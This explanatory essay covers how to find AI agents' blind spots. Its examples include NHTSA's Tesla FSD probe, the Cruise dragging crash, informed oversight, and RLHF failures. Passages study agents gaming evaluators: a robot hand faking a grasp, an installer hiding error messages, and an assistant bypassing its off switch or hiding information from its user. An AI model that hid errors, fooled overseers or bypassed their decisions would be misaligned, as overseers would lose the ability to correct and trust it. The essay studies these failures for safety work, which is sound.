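The US regulator NHTSA is investigating Tesla's FSD, which relies on cameras alone, for this kind of failure. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when road conditions had degraded the cameras' view. In March 2026, NHTSA moved its investigation of that software to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more recent incidents for investigators to examine.

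In the crashes that NHTSA has reviewed, Tesla's FSD software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. So the same poor images that led the car to miss a vehicle also failed to trigger a timely warning.

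Tesla began working on a software update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently. NHTSA believes that Tesla could have under-reported crashes for part of the period as a result. NHTSA is therefore relying partly on incident data that has some of the same weaknesses it is investigating.

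NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, asks which conditions of reduced visibility the system cannot recognise. Tesla can't answer this from the system's warnings alone, because the system doesn't warn about conditions it fails to recognise. The letter also asks how many degraded periods two versions of the software missed in testing, and how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the test data contained. If there were too few examples, a low number of misses would be weak evidence that the software recognises these conditions.

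NHTSA also asks whether updates that reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility made the system miss more, as a higher threshold usually does. In August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer this and seven other questions. The questions about unrecognised conditions and missed degradation kept their original deadline of 12 August. The agency has raised concerns about a possible defect but has not concluded that there is one.

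### A part of the gripper that no tool measured

A test that uses the agent's own sensors can also miss a danger that the agent doesn't measure, even if every measurement is correct. Yang and Xu (2026) give an example in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*. A language model controlled a simulated robot arm through nine tools, which let it examine the scene, check the robot's state, and move the arm and its two-fingered gripper. This model stayed the same, but a second model analyzed its failures and rewrote its instructions. The instructions could include a fact about the robot's body only if they cited a measurement from one of the tools.

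The robot had to rearrange objects on a table using at most 14 requests to the model per task. In five runs of the improvement procedure, the improved instructions led to 18 to 42 more successes in 99 test episodes than the original instructions. But across all the experiments, the arm or gripper touched the table in seven test episodes, which the researchers classed as unsafe, and all seven used improved instructions.

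Yang and Xu replayed the seven episodes and found that the back of the gripper's right finger had touched the table first each time. With the gripper pointing straight down, this part was 12 millimetres lower than the tip, but the tools reported only the position of the tip. In six episodes, the model had moved the tip to what it measured as 12 millimetres above the table. The back of the finger was then only a fraction of a millimetre above the table, and it made contact when the gripper moved slightly as it closed. In the seventh, the gripper was tilted by 8.5 degrees, and the finger touched the table while the tip was still 20 millimetres above it.

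A test that used the tip height would have passed all seven episodes. The researchers caught them because their checker read the true position of every part from the simulator. The program that rewrote the instructions learned that some training episodes had been unsafe, and it could have advised the robot to leave more room. But none of its information showed how much room the finger needed. The rule that every fact must cite a measurement kept guesswork out of the instructions, but it also kept out the amount of room needed.

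Even a ground-truth check can miss a rare fault if it runs too few episodes. The researchers accepted new instructions only if they caused no more unsafe episodes than the old ones in 72 validation episodes. One accepted set later caused two contacts in 198 test episodes, a rate of about 1%. If that was its true rate, a 72-episode validation would include no contacts almost half the time.

Seven contacts are limited evidence, and they were between a simulated gripper and a table, with no person involved. The robot also left more tasks unfinished under the original instructions, so it had fewer chances to touch the table. Yang and Xu conclude that the software that moves the arm should refuse any command that would bring the gripper too low, whatever the model's instructions are.

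### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco made a more serious error about its own body. The main account comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise, which develops driverless taxis, and its owner, General Motors, hired the firm to investigate Cruise's dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed the report with a Californian regulator.

At about 9:29 p.m., a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it before it stopped. She survived with serious injuries.

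Cruise also commissioned a technical analysis from the engineering firm Exponent, whose findings Carrier Management (2024) summarised. The car had failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. These errors led it to keep moving instead of making an emergency stop. The perception failure continued after the collision, so the car chose its next action based on an incorrect representation of what had happened. A test that accepted the car's classification of the collision as fact could show only whether pulling over was the right response to that classification.

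The car's cameras had nevertheless recorded the dragging. A 45-second video from nine cameras showed it, but the first video staff could view that night was a 14-second clip that ended before the car pulled over. Shortly after midnight, Cruise's communications team drafted a statement that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but no employee received a notification until 6:28 a.m., when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading.

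People at the scene had evidence that did not depend on the car's data. A contractor who arrived to help noticed blood and skin two to three car lengths behind where the car had stopped, and photographed the trail. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer who had examined technical data from Cruise's remote assistance centre told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath. The car's interpretation was wrong, but the raw recordings and the marks on the road were good evidence of what had happened, so the delay came from how Cruise handled that evidence.

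On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, saying the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel concluded that staff had meant to show officials the full video but had not pointed out the dragging, and that connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly. The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors, but none of the officials.

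Cruise said the crash was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles of driving. Even a perfect count of previous injuries would therefore not have shown that the car could lose track of a person underneath it.

### What own-sensor tests can establish

Tests that use a robot's own sensors are popular because the robot already produces a log, and a program can score 10,000 hours of it quickly. A person watching video of the same hours at normal speed, 40 hours a week, would need nearly five years. Covering that many hours matters because some faults appear only in rare combinations of route, load and traffic.

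These tests are also good at finding faults that don't depend on missing someone. In the warehouse example, the log showed the late braking, which probably wouldn't have occurred during a short test with independent cameras. Of the 956 crashes in NHTSA's Autopilot review, 145 involved a loss of control on a slippery road. In another 111, the driver appeared to have switched off automatic steering by accident. A car's records of its speed, steering and active systems can reveal such problems even if its sensors detect no pedestrians. The data from the Uber car in Tempe also showed most of what went wrong there, because the car's sensors had detected Elaine Herzberg.

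Some perception faults leave signs in the agent's own data. If a detector reports a person at five metres, loses them at four and finds them again at two, software can flag the gap. Fixy looks for missing labels in a similar way, by combining successive observations. But if the detector never reports the person at all, there is no gap in a track for the software to flag.

The danger to people has two parts:

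rate of dangerous approaches = rate of missed encounters × chance of danger after a miss + rate of detected encounters × chance of danger after a detection

An own-sensor test can estimate the chance of danger after a detection. In the warehouse, the robot braked late in one of 1,881 encounters. That result is useful and correct if the operator states that it covers only encounters in which the detector reported the person. To estimate how often the robot endangers people, the operator also needs the rate of encounters the detector missed, which the robot's log can't provide.

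The same condition applies when developers compare two versions of an agent. If only the braking software has changed and the robot takes the same routes, both versions miss the same people, so developers can use the log to compare their braking fairly. If the detector or the routes have changed, a fall in recorded danger could mean the robot has become safer or it now misses more people. A log that shows a robot driving fast towards a detected person is good reason to stop it and investigate, but a clean log is much weaker evidence that the robot is safe to run.

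## Overseers who cannot observe what the agent acts on

Tests that use the agent's own sensors fail because they have the same blind spots as the agent. An overseer with separate information could catch what the tests miss, but overseers often know less than the agent does. This can be true even when the agent has no camera. An agent that installs software may read error messages that its user never opens, and an agent that writes a report may have searched thousands of documents.

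An overseer can lack the agent's inputs, for example when a robot uploads its list of detections and deletes the images. It can also have all the inputs but be unable to interpret them or get through them all. Few people could find a kneeling picker in a table of laser distances, and few would read thousands of documents before approving a one-page summary. In both cases the overseer may approve actions that it would reject if it knew what the agent knows, and training strengthens whatever the overseer approves.

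Sometimes the overseer observes something that the agent doesn't. A supervisor with a ceiling camera might see pickers whom the robot's detector misses, and could penalise the robot for passing them at full speed. The robot still couldn't tell an occupied aisle from an empty one, but it could learn that fast trips down the dim aisle score badly. It would then slow down even when the aisle was empty, but that small delay is worth accepting to avoid hitting anyone.

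### Informed oversight

In 2016, Paul Christiano described the informed oversight problem, which is the difficulty of judging an agent that knows things its overseer doesn't. In his example, as Saunders restates it, an agent must write an original critical analysis using the books in a library. The overseer wants to prevent plagiarism but can look at only a small fraction of the books when it sets the reward. An agent that copies from an obscure book can therefore earn as much reward as one that writes its own analysis.

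Making the overseer smarter does not solve this. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) describes an agent that solves a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions and hands over only part of its answer. The overseer wants parts that belong to a complete solution. It can find complete solutions itself, but most of them don't match the agent's part, so it can't tell whether that part belongs to one. In another example, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. If it can't detect the messages, it has to give every picture the same score, and the agent gains nothing by leaving them out.

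The overseer's score works as a reward if it is the best estimate of an action's true value that anyone could make with the agent's knowledge. Otherwise the agent can predict which actions the overseer will overrate and gain by choosing them. The overseer doesn't need to know everything about the world, because the agent can't exploit errors that are unrelated to anything it knows.

Even this may not be enough for an agent that learns by trial and error. Through training, the warehouse robot can come to associate the dim aisle with overly generous scores, even though it doesn't know that pickers kneel there. So the overseer has to consider what the agent's inputs could reveal about the overseer's mistakes, whether or not the agent has worked it out.

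One proposed solution is to show the overseer the agent's reasoning along with its output. As jessicat points out, the overseer must then understand something about how the agent's mind is built. Christiano also raised the possibility of rewarding the agent for an informative explanation by adding a bonus to the overseer's score for the action. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, objects that this fails when a good explanation lowers the score. Suppose a copied analysis scores 8 if the overseer doesn't learn of the copying and 0 if it does, and a full explanation earns a bonus of 3. The agent gets 8 if it copies without explaining and 3 if it copies and explains. A bonus of 9 would lead the agent to explain, but it would also reward it highly for plagiarism.

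### Penalties that rise as detection gets less likely

Saunders's other proposal, the penalty that grows as the chance of detection shrinks, does not require an explanation from the agent. He takes the principle from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must be larger when it is less certain.

Suppose the library has 10,000 books, the overseer checks 100 of them at random, and an analysis can score at most 10. If the agent copies from one book, the overseer has a 1% chance of checking that book. If the penalty for detected copying is 10 / 0.01 = 1,000, copying earns at most 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1 on average. An honest analysis with any positive score is therefore better, even though the overseer checks only 1% of the books.

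This works in theory because the agent understands the rule, which Saunders lists as one of his assumptions. That assumption matters a great deal for an agent that learns from experience, because it has an even chance of copying 69 times in a row without a penalty, and each success would strengthen the habit. The overseer must also be able to recognise the copying once it has the right book open. Someone who mistakes the kneeling picker in an image for a shadow would not impose the penalty, however large it was.

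An agent that might plagiarise by accident poses a different problem. Saunders compares an essay on Shakespeare with an essay on an obscure blog post. So much has been written about Shakespeare that an essay on him could accidentally resemble several books at once. Suppose each essay has a 10% chance of accidental plagiarism, in which case the Shakespeare essay would resemble three books and the other only one. The expected penalty is 10% × 3% × 1,000 = 3 points for the Shakespeare essay and 1 point for the other. The agent would choose the blog post even if the Shakespeare essay were worth 1.5 points more, only because its mistakes there would be harder to find.

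The overseer could avoid this by setting a separate penalty for each essay, based on that essay's chance of detection. The agent would then lose 1 point for each essay. But Saunders considers it unrealistic to expect the overseer to know these chances. A deliberately low estimate still keeps known plagiarism from benefiting the agent, but it also makes the agent too cautious about honest work.

The scheme fails to protect if the operator overestimates recall. Suppose a warehouse operator wants an average penalty of 100 and believes that recall in the dim aisle is 90%. It will set the penalty for each detected approach at about 111. If recall is actually 30%, the average penalty is only about 33. Operators are most likely to make this mistake in a blind spot they haven't discovered, so the scheme is better suited to spot checks whose odds the overseer controls, such as a random draw of books.

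### A hand in front of the camera

People can misjudge an agent even while they watch it. In the experiments of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, simulated robots and game-playing agents learned from human judgements instead of a programmed reward. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned to assign rewards that would explain these choices, using the formula

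chance that the person prefers clip 1 = *e*^*R*₁ / (*e*^*R*₁ + *e*^*R*₂)

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. The agent trained on the predicted rewards while people went on comparing new clips. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, where it only appeared to be gripping it. A single camera records the direction of each point but not its distance, so a hand well in front of an object can cover the same part of the image as a hand closed around it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

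Evaluators preferred clips that looked like a grasp. Lining up with the object is presumably easier than picking it up, so an agent learning by trial and error would tend to find the illusion first.

More feedback of the same kind would not have corrected the false grasp, because a person who watched it again would approve of it again. Christiano and colleagues found that such feedback can correct other errors. When the reward network learned only from clips made early in training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. A person who watches such a rally can see that nobody is scoring, so new comparisons correct the network.

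The researchers also allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Random mistakes cancel out over many comparisons, but a misleading camera angle pushes every evaluator towards the same wrong answer.

Some facts never reach the evaluator. The standard versions of these robot tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because a human supervisor can't see torques directly. This was reasonable in a study of human preferences, but it means that training on human judgements of video clips doesn't directly reward a robot for being gentle. On a real robot, an engineer could restore the penalty with a force sensor, since the motors' effort is easy to measure.

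### Feedback from people who see part of the scene

The grasping robot is one case of a general result. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people who compare an agent's behaviour after seeing only part of what happened. Each person uses what they saw to form a belief about what really happened, and values the episode at its average reward under that belief. The training method, however, assumes that the person saw everything. With enough comparisons, it therefore trains the agent to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the person, whatever its true value.

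The gap can run in either direction. If an episode looks better than it is, the difference is the person's overestimation error. If it looks worse, the difference is the underestimation error. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the average overestimation error is higher, and the policy looks better to the person.
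- **Overjustification:** the average underestimation error is lower, but the policy's true value is lower too.

Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour discussing what to do next. If the student spends the whole hour proving how much work there was, the adviser is better informed, but the meeting is worse because it leaves no time to discuss next steps.

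Lang and colleagues prove that deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only ways to fail when the same events always produce the same observation. If a policy scores best on the feedback but is not truly best, it must show one or both when compared with a truly best policy that scores lower on the feedback.

Neither definition mentions intent. If an overseer believes a clean log, the robot in the dim aisle shows deceptive inflation compared with one that uses the main hall. But the proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole situation, which the warehouse robot can't.

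#### An installation with hidden errors

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the card for computing. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add an instruction that hides error messages. If the installation fails and the error is hidden, the agent loses a further *r* points, because the user dislikes not being told.

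The user sees only the log. If the drivers appear in the log but CUDA does not, the agent either stopped or failed and hid the error. Let *h* be the probability that the user assigns to a hidden failure. In the table, *r* = 5 and the installation has a 50% chance of succeeding.

| After installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value if *h* = 20% | Apparent value if *h* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
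| Stop | 1 | −1 | −7 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 1 | 5 | 2 |

The best policy is to try the installation and log any errors. But a trusting user, with *h* at 20%, trains the agent to hide errors, because hiding them appears to be worth 5 points when it is really worth 1. A suspicious user, with *h* at 80%, trains the agent to log them.

The threshold comes from comparing the two kinds of failure. A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. A log with nothing about CUDA looks to the user like 1 − *h* × (5 + *r*). Hiding the error looks better when the second number is higher, which happens when

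*h* < 5 / (5 + *r*)

With *r* = 5, the threshold is 50%. If the user minds hidden errors much more, with *r* = 45, a suspicion of just over 10% makes honest logging the better choice. If the user doesn't mind at all, the agent learns to hide errors unless the user is certain that a silent log means a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues also trained agents on the choices of a simulated user, and the agents switched policies where the formula predicts.

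A user's suspicion can also lead the agent to make worse choices. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of success. Trying it with the errors logged is then worth −2.5, so the agent should stop at the drivers and keep its 1 point. But to a user with *h* at 80%, stopping looks like −7, because the silent log suggests a hidden failure. In this case of overjustification, the agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better to the user than a silent log.

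A user cannot teach the agent to stop in that situation through comparisons alone, however suspicious they are. Hiding errors produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so it always looks at least as good.

### When feedback reveals the true reward

A training method with an accurate model of what the user sees and believes could try to correct for the user's limited view. Here *G* is the list of true values of every possible course of events, and *B* is the table of beliefs that turns those values into the average the user assigns to each log. The user's choices determine *BG*, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Lang and colleagues prove that these choices also determine *G*, again up to a constant, exactly when no change to the rewards could alter *G* while leaving *BG* the same.

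The CUDA example fails this condition. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the user thinks both versions are equally likely, we could add 100 points to the value of the version with suppressed errors and subtract 100 from the other without changing any of the user's choices. An agent trained on these altered values would hide errors, and nobody could tell from the feedback that the values were wrong.

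The condition holds in another of the paper's examples. The agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the log shows only failures, so a silent log means either that NumPy was installed successfully or that the agent didn't try to install it. The value of not trying can be worked out from other logs that the user interprets without doubt. Suppose that value is 1, and the user values a silent log at 3.5 while believing that success and no attempt are equally likely. A silent success must then be worth 6, since the average of 1 and 6 is 3.5.

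Lang and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that accounted for the simulated user's beliefs, in four settings of these examples. Ordinary training never found the best policy. The corrected method found it in three settings, but the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because the feedback still left the true values ambiguous.

The corrected method requires knowing what the user would believe about every log that could appear, and beliefs differ from person to person. Small mistakes in the assumed beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values, provided that exact beliefs would determine those values. But real users don't form beliefs about every detail of a computer's state, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features that matter to them. They also suggest combining many judgements from partial observations,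 which are easy to collect, with a few from full observations, which take more effort. This second approach seems more promising for robots, because an operator who reviews independent footage of even a small share of trips doesn't have to guess what a colleague believes about an empty log.

### An assistant that does not wait for permission

An agent could avoid some of these problems by asking before it acts. The off-switch game, a mathematical model from 2017, supports this idea. In it, an AI assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Both want the same outcome, but only the human knows which outcome that is. If the human is rational and knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant never does better by acting without waiting for her decision.

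Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the assistant knows. In their main example, a user asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that suits either the old version or the new one, also with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. The code has these payoffs for both of them if it runs, and nothing happens if it doesn't:

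| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, the average payoff from running the code would be (3 − 5) / 2 = −1, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, it would be (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2, so she agrees. The average payoff over both versions is 1.

The pair does better if the assistant runs old-version code at once and waits only when it has written new-version code. Running the old-version code averages (3 − 1) / 2 = 1. When the assistant waits, the user can infer that the code is for the new version, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which averages 2.5. The overall average is 1.75, the highest they can reach without talking. In the model's terms, the best possible assistant bypasses the off switch half the time, even though it shares the user's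 aims and she is perfectly rational.

The assistant would have no reason to bypass her if it could tell her which code it had written. She would then allow only the two combinations with positive payoffs, and the average payoff would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant loses nothing by always waiting if it can pass on everything it has observed, or if it observes nothing useful that the human doesn't already know.

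Partly improving an overseer's view can make an agent defer to her less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the user at first knows only the first digit of the version number, and the best assistant always defers to her. When she learns the full number, the best assistant starts to run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3 because her extra knowledge lets them divide the work better. Garber and colleagues show that giving the assistant less information, or letting it send a limited message, can also make it defer less often.

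Bypassing the user is good for her in this game because the payoffs include everything she cares about. Garber and colleagues caution that a payoff function may leave out some of her preferences, and they list other simplifications, such as having only one decision and no penalty for asking.

The assistant also has to identify the version of its own code correctly. If it mistakes new-version code for old-version code 20% of the time and runs it at once, the average payoff falls from 1.75 to 1.5, which is still better than always waiting. But 5% of all requests now crash the user's computer without giving her the chance to refuse. If a crash stands for an injury, few people would accept those injuries for a higher average payoff. An agent with a blind spot can bypass its overseer in just the cases where the overseer's knowledge would have prevented the harm.

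### Hiding information to help

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even a rule that an assistant must never reduce what a person can see can rule out the best behaviour. In their model, a human and an assistant again share a goal, which only the human fully knows, and each observes part of the situation. An action interferes with the human's observations if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would give her more information. Such interference differs from the input tampering discussed earlier, in which an agent alters the inputs to its own reward.

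An assistant that knows nothing the human doesn't know never needs to interfere with what the human observes. In one example, the assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine that keeps no log, with a 50% chance of success. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment would average −0.5, so she does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant first switches logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success and averages 0.5. The best assistant here reveals its errors because it aims at the true payoff. In Lang and colleagues' example, the assistant is trained by a trusting user and learns to hide its errors, because it aims at the user's impression of the payoff.

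When the assistant knows something the human doesn't, it can help her by hiding information. Suppose she asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA. She can't tell which ones are compatible with her other software, but the assistant can. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. If three versions are available and only one is compatible, she picks the right one a third of the time from the full list and every time if the assistant removes the other two. Every optimal solution to a problem of this kind involves interfering with what the human observes.

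Whether the human has lost information depends on what she knows about the assistant. If she sees a short list without knowing why versions are missing, she learns less than she would have from the full list. But if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can infer from the short list which versions are compatible, which she could not do from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for a whole policy, and they prove that there is always an optimal solution that avoids this kind of interference. They prefer "interference" to "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world.

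That solution may require the human to behave strangely, however. In another example, the assistant needs to know whether she prefers machines built around graphics processors or ordinary processors, but only machines with ordinary processors are available. She could signal her preference through an agreed code, such as picking the first machine on the list. If she picks the machine she likes best instead, the assistant can learn what it needs only by making one of the machines look like the other type, which would be interference by either definition. The assistant would not need to interfere if she had a way to state her preferences.

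Assistants can also have a reason to interfere with what people see when people make mistakes. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual page gives the exact values, and a short summary gives only the better setting. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose wrongly more often when the options seem closer in value, using the same type of formula as in the clip comparisons. With the summary, the person expects the better setting to be worth 4 and picks it 98% of the time. With the manual, she picks it 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7 but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. The average payoff is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so an assistant that aims for the best result shows her the summary. The difference is small, and it depends on a formula that the researchers did not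 test on people in this paper.

They also measured how hiding options affects a person's payoff in a simulated shopping task. A person chooses one of five products, each worth the sum of two qualities. She sees one quality of every product, and the assistant sees the other quality of some of them and can hide products from her. When the assistant had no private information, each product it hid lowered the average payoff. Hiding products helped more when the assistant knew more, but hiding too many wasted too much of what she knew. When the person chose almost at random, it was best for the assistant to hide every product but one, which made the choice for her.

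An overseer who catches an assistant hiding something therefore can't conclude that it has bad aims. A short list of software versions looks the same whether the assistant removed the incompatible ones to help the user or the cheaper ones to help a supplier. The overseer would learn more by giving the assistant an easy way to explain which versions are incompatible and why. If the assistant could send unlimited messages with no effort on either side, it wouldn't need to hide versions to pass on what it knows, provided its aims were good. If it still hid them, its private knowledge would be a less plausible explanation. Real messages take time to read, though, and people misunderstand them, as Emmons and colleagues acknowledge.

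Good aims don't make the hiding safe either. The helpful assistant in these proofs is right about which versions are compatible, but an agent could also hide information because of a mistake. A robot might remove probable false alarms from its log so that a busy overseer can concentrate on real people. If it mistakes kneeling pickers for pallets, it will remove them too, and the overseer will put more trust in a shorter, less accurate log. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. For the robot, that would mean marking each entry it leaves out and keeping the original images where the overseer can open them.

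## How to find the blind spots before an agent is deployed

To recognise an agent's blind spots before it works near people, developers need an independent record of where people are during testing. This record must not rely on the agent's sensors, models or training data. If the agent is a robot, a tester can use the record to list every moment when a person was within two metres of it, then count as misses the moments when its detector didn't report the person.

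### Knowing where people really are

Each of the usual references leaves something out:

| Reference | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | The exact position and posture of every simulated person | Anything the simulator doesn't reproduce |
| Overhead cameras, with people reviewing the footage | Where everyone in view was, and what they were doing | People under shelves or in the dark |
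| Motion capture, which tracks markers on the body with several cameras | The position of each limb, often to within a millimetre | Anyone without markers, and anywhere outside the equipped room |
| Worn radio tags | Which workers were nearby, even in the dark or behind a shelf | Visitors without tags, and everyone's posture |

An overhead camera is not an independent check if the operator runs the robot's own detector on the camera's footage. That detector may also miss most people from directly above, as the one in Taiwo and Ekechi's tests did. Motion capture can disturb the test because its markers are often reflective, and reflective strips made some of the car braking systems in Kidd and Spivey's study perform worse. Any reference must also share a clock with the robot. At two metres per second, a half-second clock error puts the robot's recorded position off by a metre, which is half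 the distance in the warehouse operator's rule.

A simulator is usually the cheapest reference, and collisions in it don't hurt real people. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents safety tests for learning agents, built on the engine of the video game Doom. The agent receives only a camera image with a 90-degree field of view, but the game engine records the harm. In one task, the agent shoots explosive barrels while bystanders wander about, and injuring a bystander counts against it even if the camera didn't show that person. The paper also maps where agents spend their time as training proceeds. A similar map of the warehouse would show trips shifting to the dim aisle.

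When a detector misses a person, the tester also needs to know whether that person was visible to the camera. In a simulated street, *SEPose* (2025) traces lines from the camera to points on each pedestrian's body. If something blocks every line, the person was hidden and a better detector wouldn't help. If the lines are clear, the person was in plain view and the detector failed to detect them.

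In the construction scenes that Agarwal and colleagues rendered, the choice of 3D models affected recall as much as posture did, so recall on simulated workers is a poor estimate of recall on a real site. Comparing two postures of the same models is more informative.

Tests in a simulator can also miss large errors. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) examines networks that estimate a spacecraft's orientation from images. On real images under harsh light, their median errors were 64 to 88 degrees, and their confidence scores didn't reflect errors that large. Testers should therefore repeat the worst simulated cases with real sensors, for example with a mannequin kneeling in the aisle.

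### Varying pose, viewpoint and light

The most direct way to find a blind spot is to change the scene until the detector fails. Alcorn and colleagues did this by rotating objects at random, but random sampling is inefficient when only rare combinations of settings cause a failure. If a blind spot covers a tenth of the range of each of five settings, it contains one in 100,000 possible scenes. A test of 10,000 random scenes would have about a 10% chance of including one of them.

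In *SADA*, Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020) trained a network to propose scenes that a detector would get wrong. They placed 3D models of vehicles, furniture and other objects in a virtual city scene and varied eight settings, including the camera's distance and angle and the direction of the light. For each of 12 kinds of object, they rendered 20,000 random scenes, ran the detector YOLOv3 on them, and kept the 100 in which it had the least confidence in the correct label. The network then learned to generate settings like those 100. A second network learned to tell the generated settings from the originals, which pushed the first to improve. They added the generated scenes to the pool and repeated the process.

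New scenes from the trained network fooled the detector 80.5% of the time, compared with 45.7% for random scenes. For bicycles, the figures were 65.8% and 13.3%. Views from above the front or rear of an object were especially likely to fool it. When the researchers photographed a toy car from the same angles, the detector made the same mistake as with the rendered images. Because the search is designed to find failures, the 80.5% doesn't estimate how often the detector fails in use.

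The trained network was most useful when there were many settings to search. Hamdi and colleagues also tested a self-driving program while varying only the weather and the camera's height and tilt. Both the network and a standard regression model found failures every time in that test. When they varied the eight settings for object detection, the regression model did no better than random sampling.

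*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of search to whole robot policies. The search varies 25 settings, such as the positions of objects, the camera and the light. Maximising only the failure rate may return many versions of one failure, so the search also rewards variety. It sorts scenes into a grid of 10,000 cells by the activity inside the robot's network at the start of each attempt, and favours failures in cells where it has found few so far. The software also repairs scenes that no longer fit the instruction. For example, if the task is to pick up the bowl next to the plate, it moves a stray bowl back beside the plate.

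The robot attempts each scene four times. If it fails all four, the search scores the scene as zero, because Zhao and colleagues want scenes where the robot sometimes succeeds and can learn from its successes. A tester looking for blind spots should remove this rule. A robot that fails a scene 90% of the time will fail all four attempts about 66% of the time, so the search would usually score one of the most dangerous scenes as zero.

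Neither search looked for missed people. To find them, a tester could add posture and clothing to the settings and score each scene by the detector's confidence in a person known to be there. A tester could also use real photographs with each person's posture labeled, as in the street images Khoshkdahan and colleagues used. Real photographs avoid the gap between simulation and reality, but they cover only the postures people happened to adopt in front of the camera. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting recall separately for each important posture, with the number of examples and a confidence interval.

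### Adversaries and failure predictors

Some failures depend on how a person moves as the robot approaches, so varying a still scene can't reveal them. To search for them, testers can use an adversary, a second agent that is rewarded when the agent under test fails.

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained adversaries against simulated humanoid robots that had already learned several contests. In one contest, a runner must get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker, after less than 3% as much training as the runner. It stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

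To test whether the runner's observations caused its falls, the researchers fixed its input to always show the blocker in a typical starting position. This runner beat the adversary 99% of the time but now lost to the normal blocker 78% of the time. Testers can similarly rerun a robot's failure with the person's true position in place of the detector's report. If the robot then slows down, the perception error caused the failure.

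Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so a tester who tried only those would have thought the runner very reliable. The robots received exact positions instead of camera images, so the experiment tested how policies respond to unusual observations and didn't involve a detector.

In a warehouse simulator, an adversary could control a picker and earn a reward whenever the robot passes within two metres of the picker at full speed. The tester would have to limit the picker to movements that real people make. Otherwise the adversary might learn to make the picker dive under the wheels, causing a collision that no robot could avoid.

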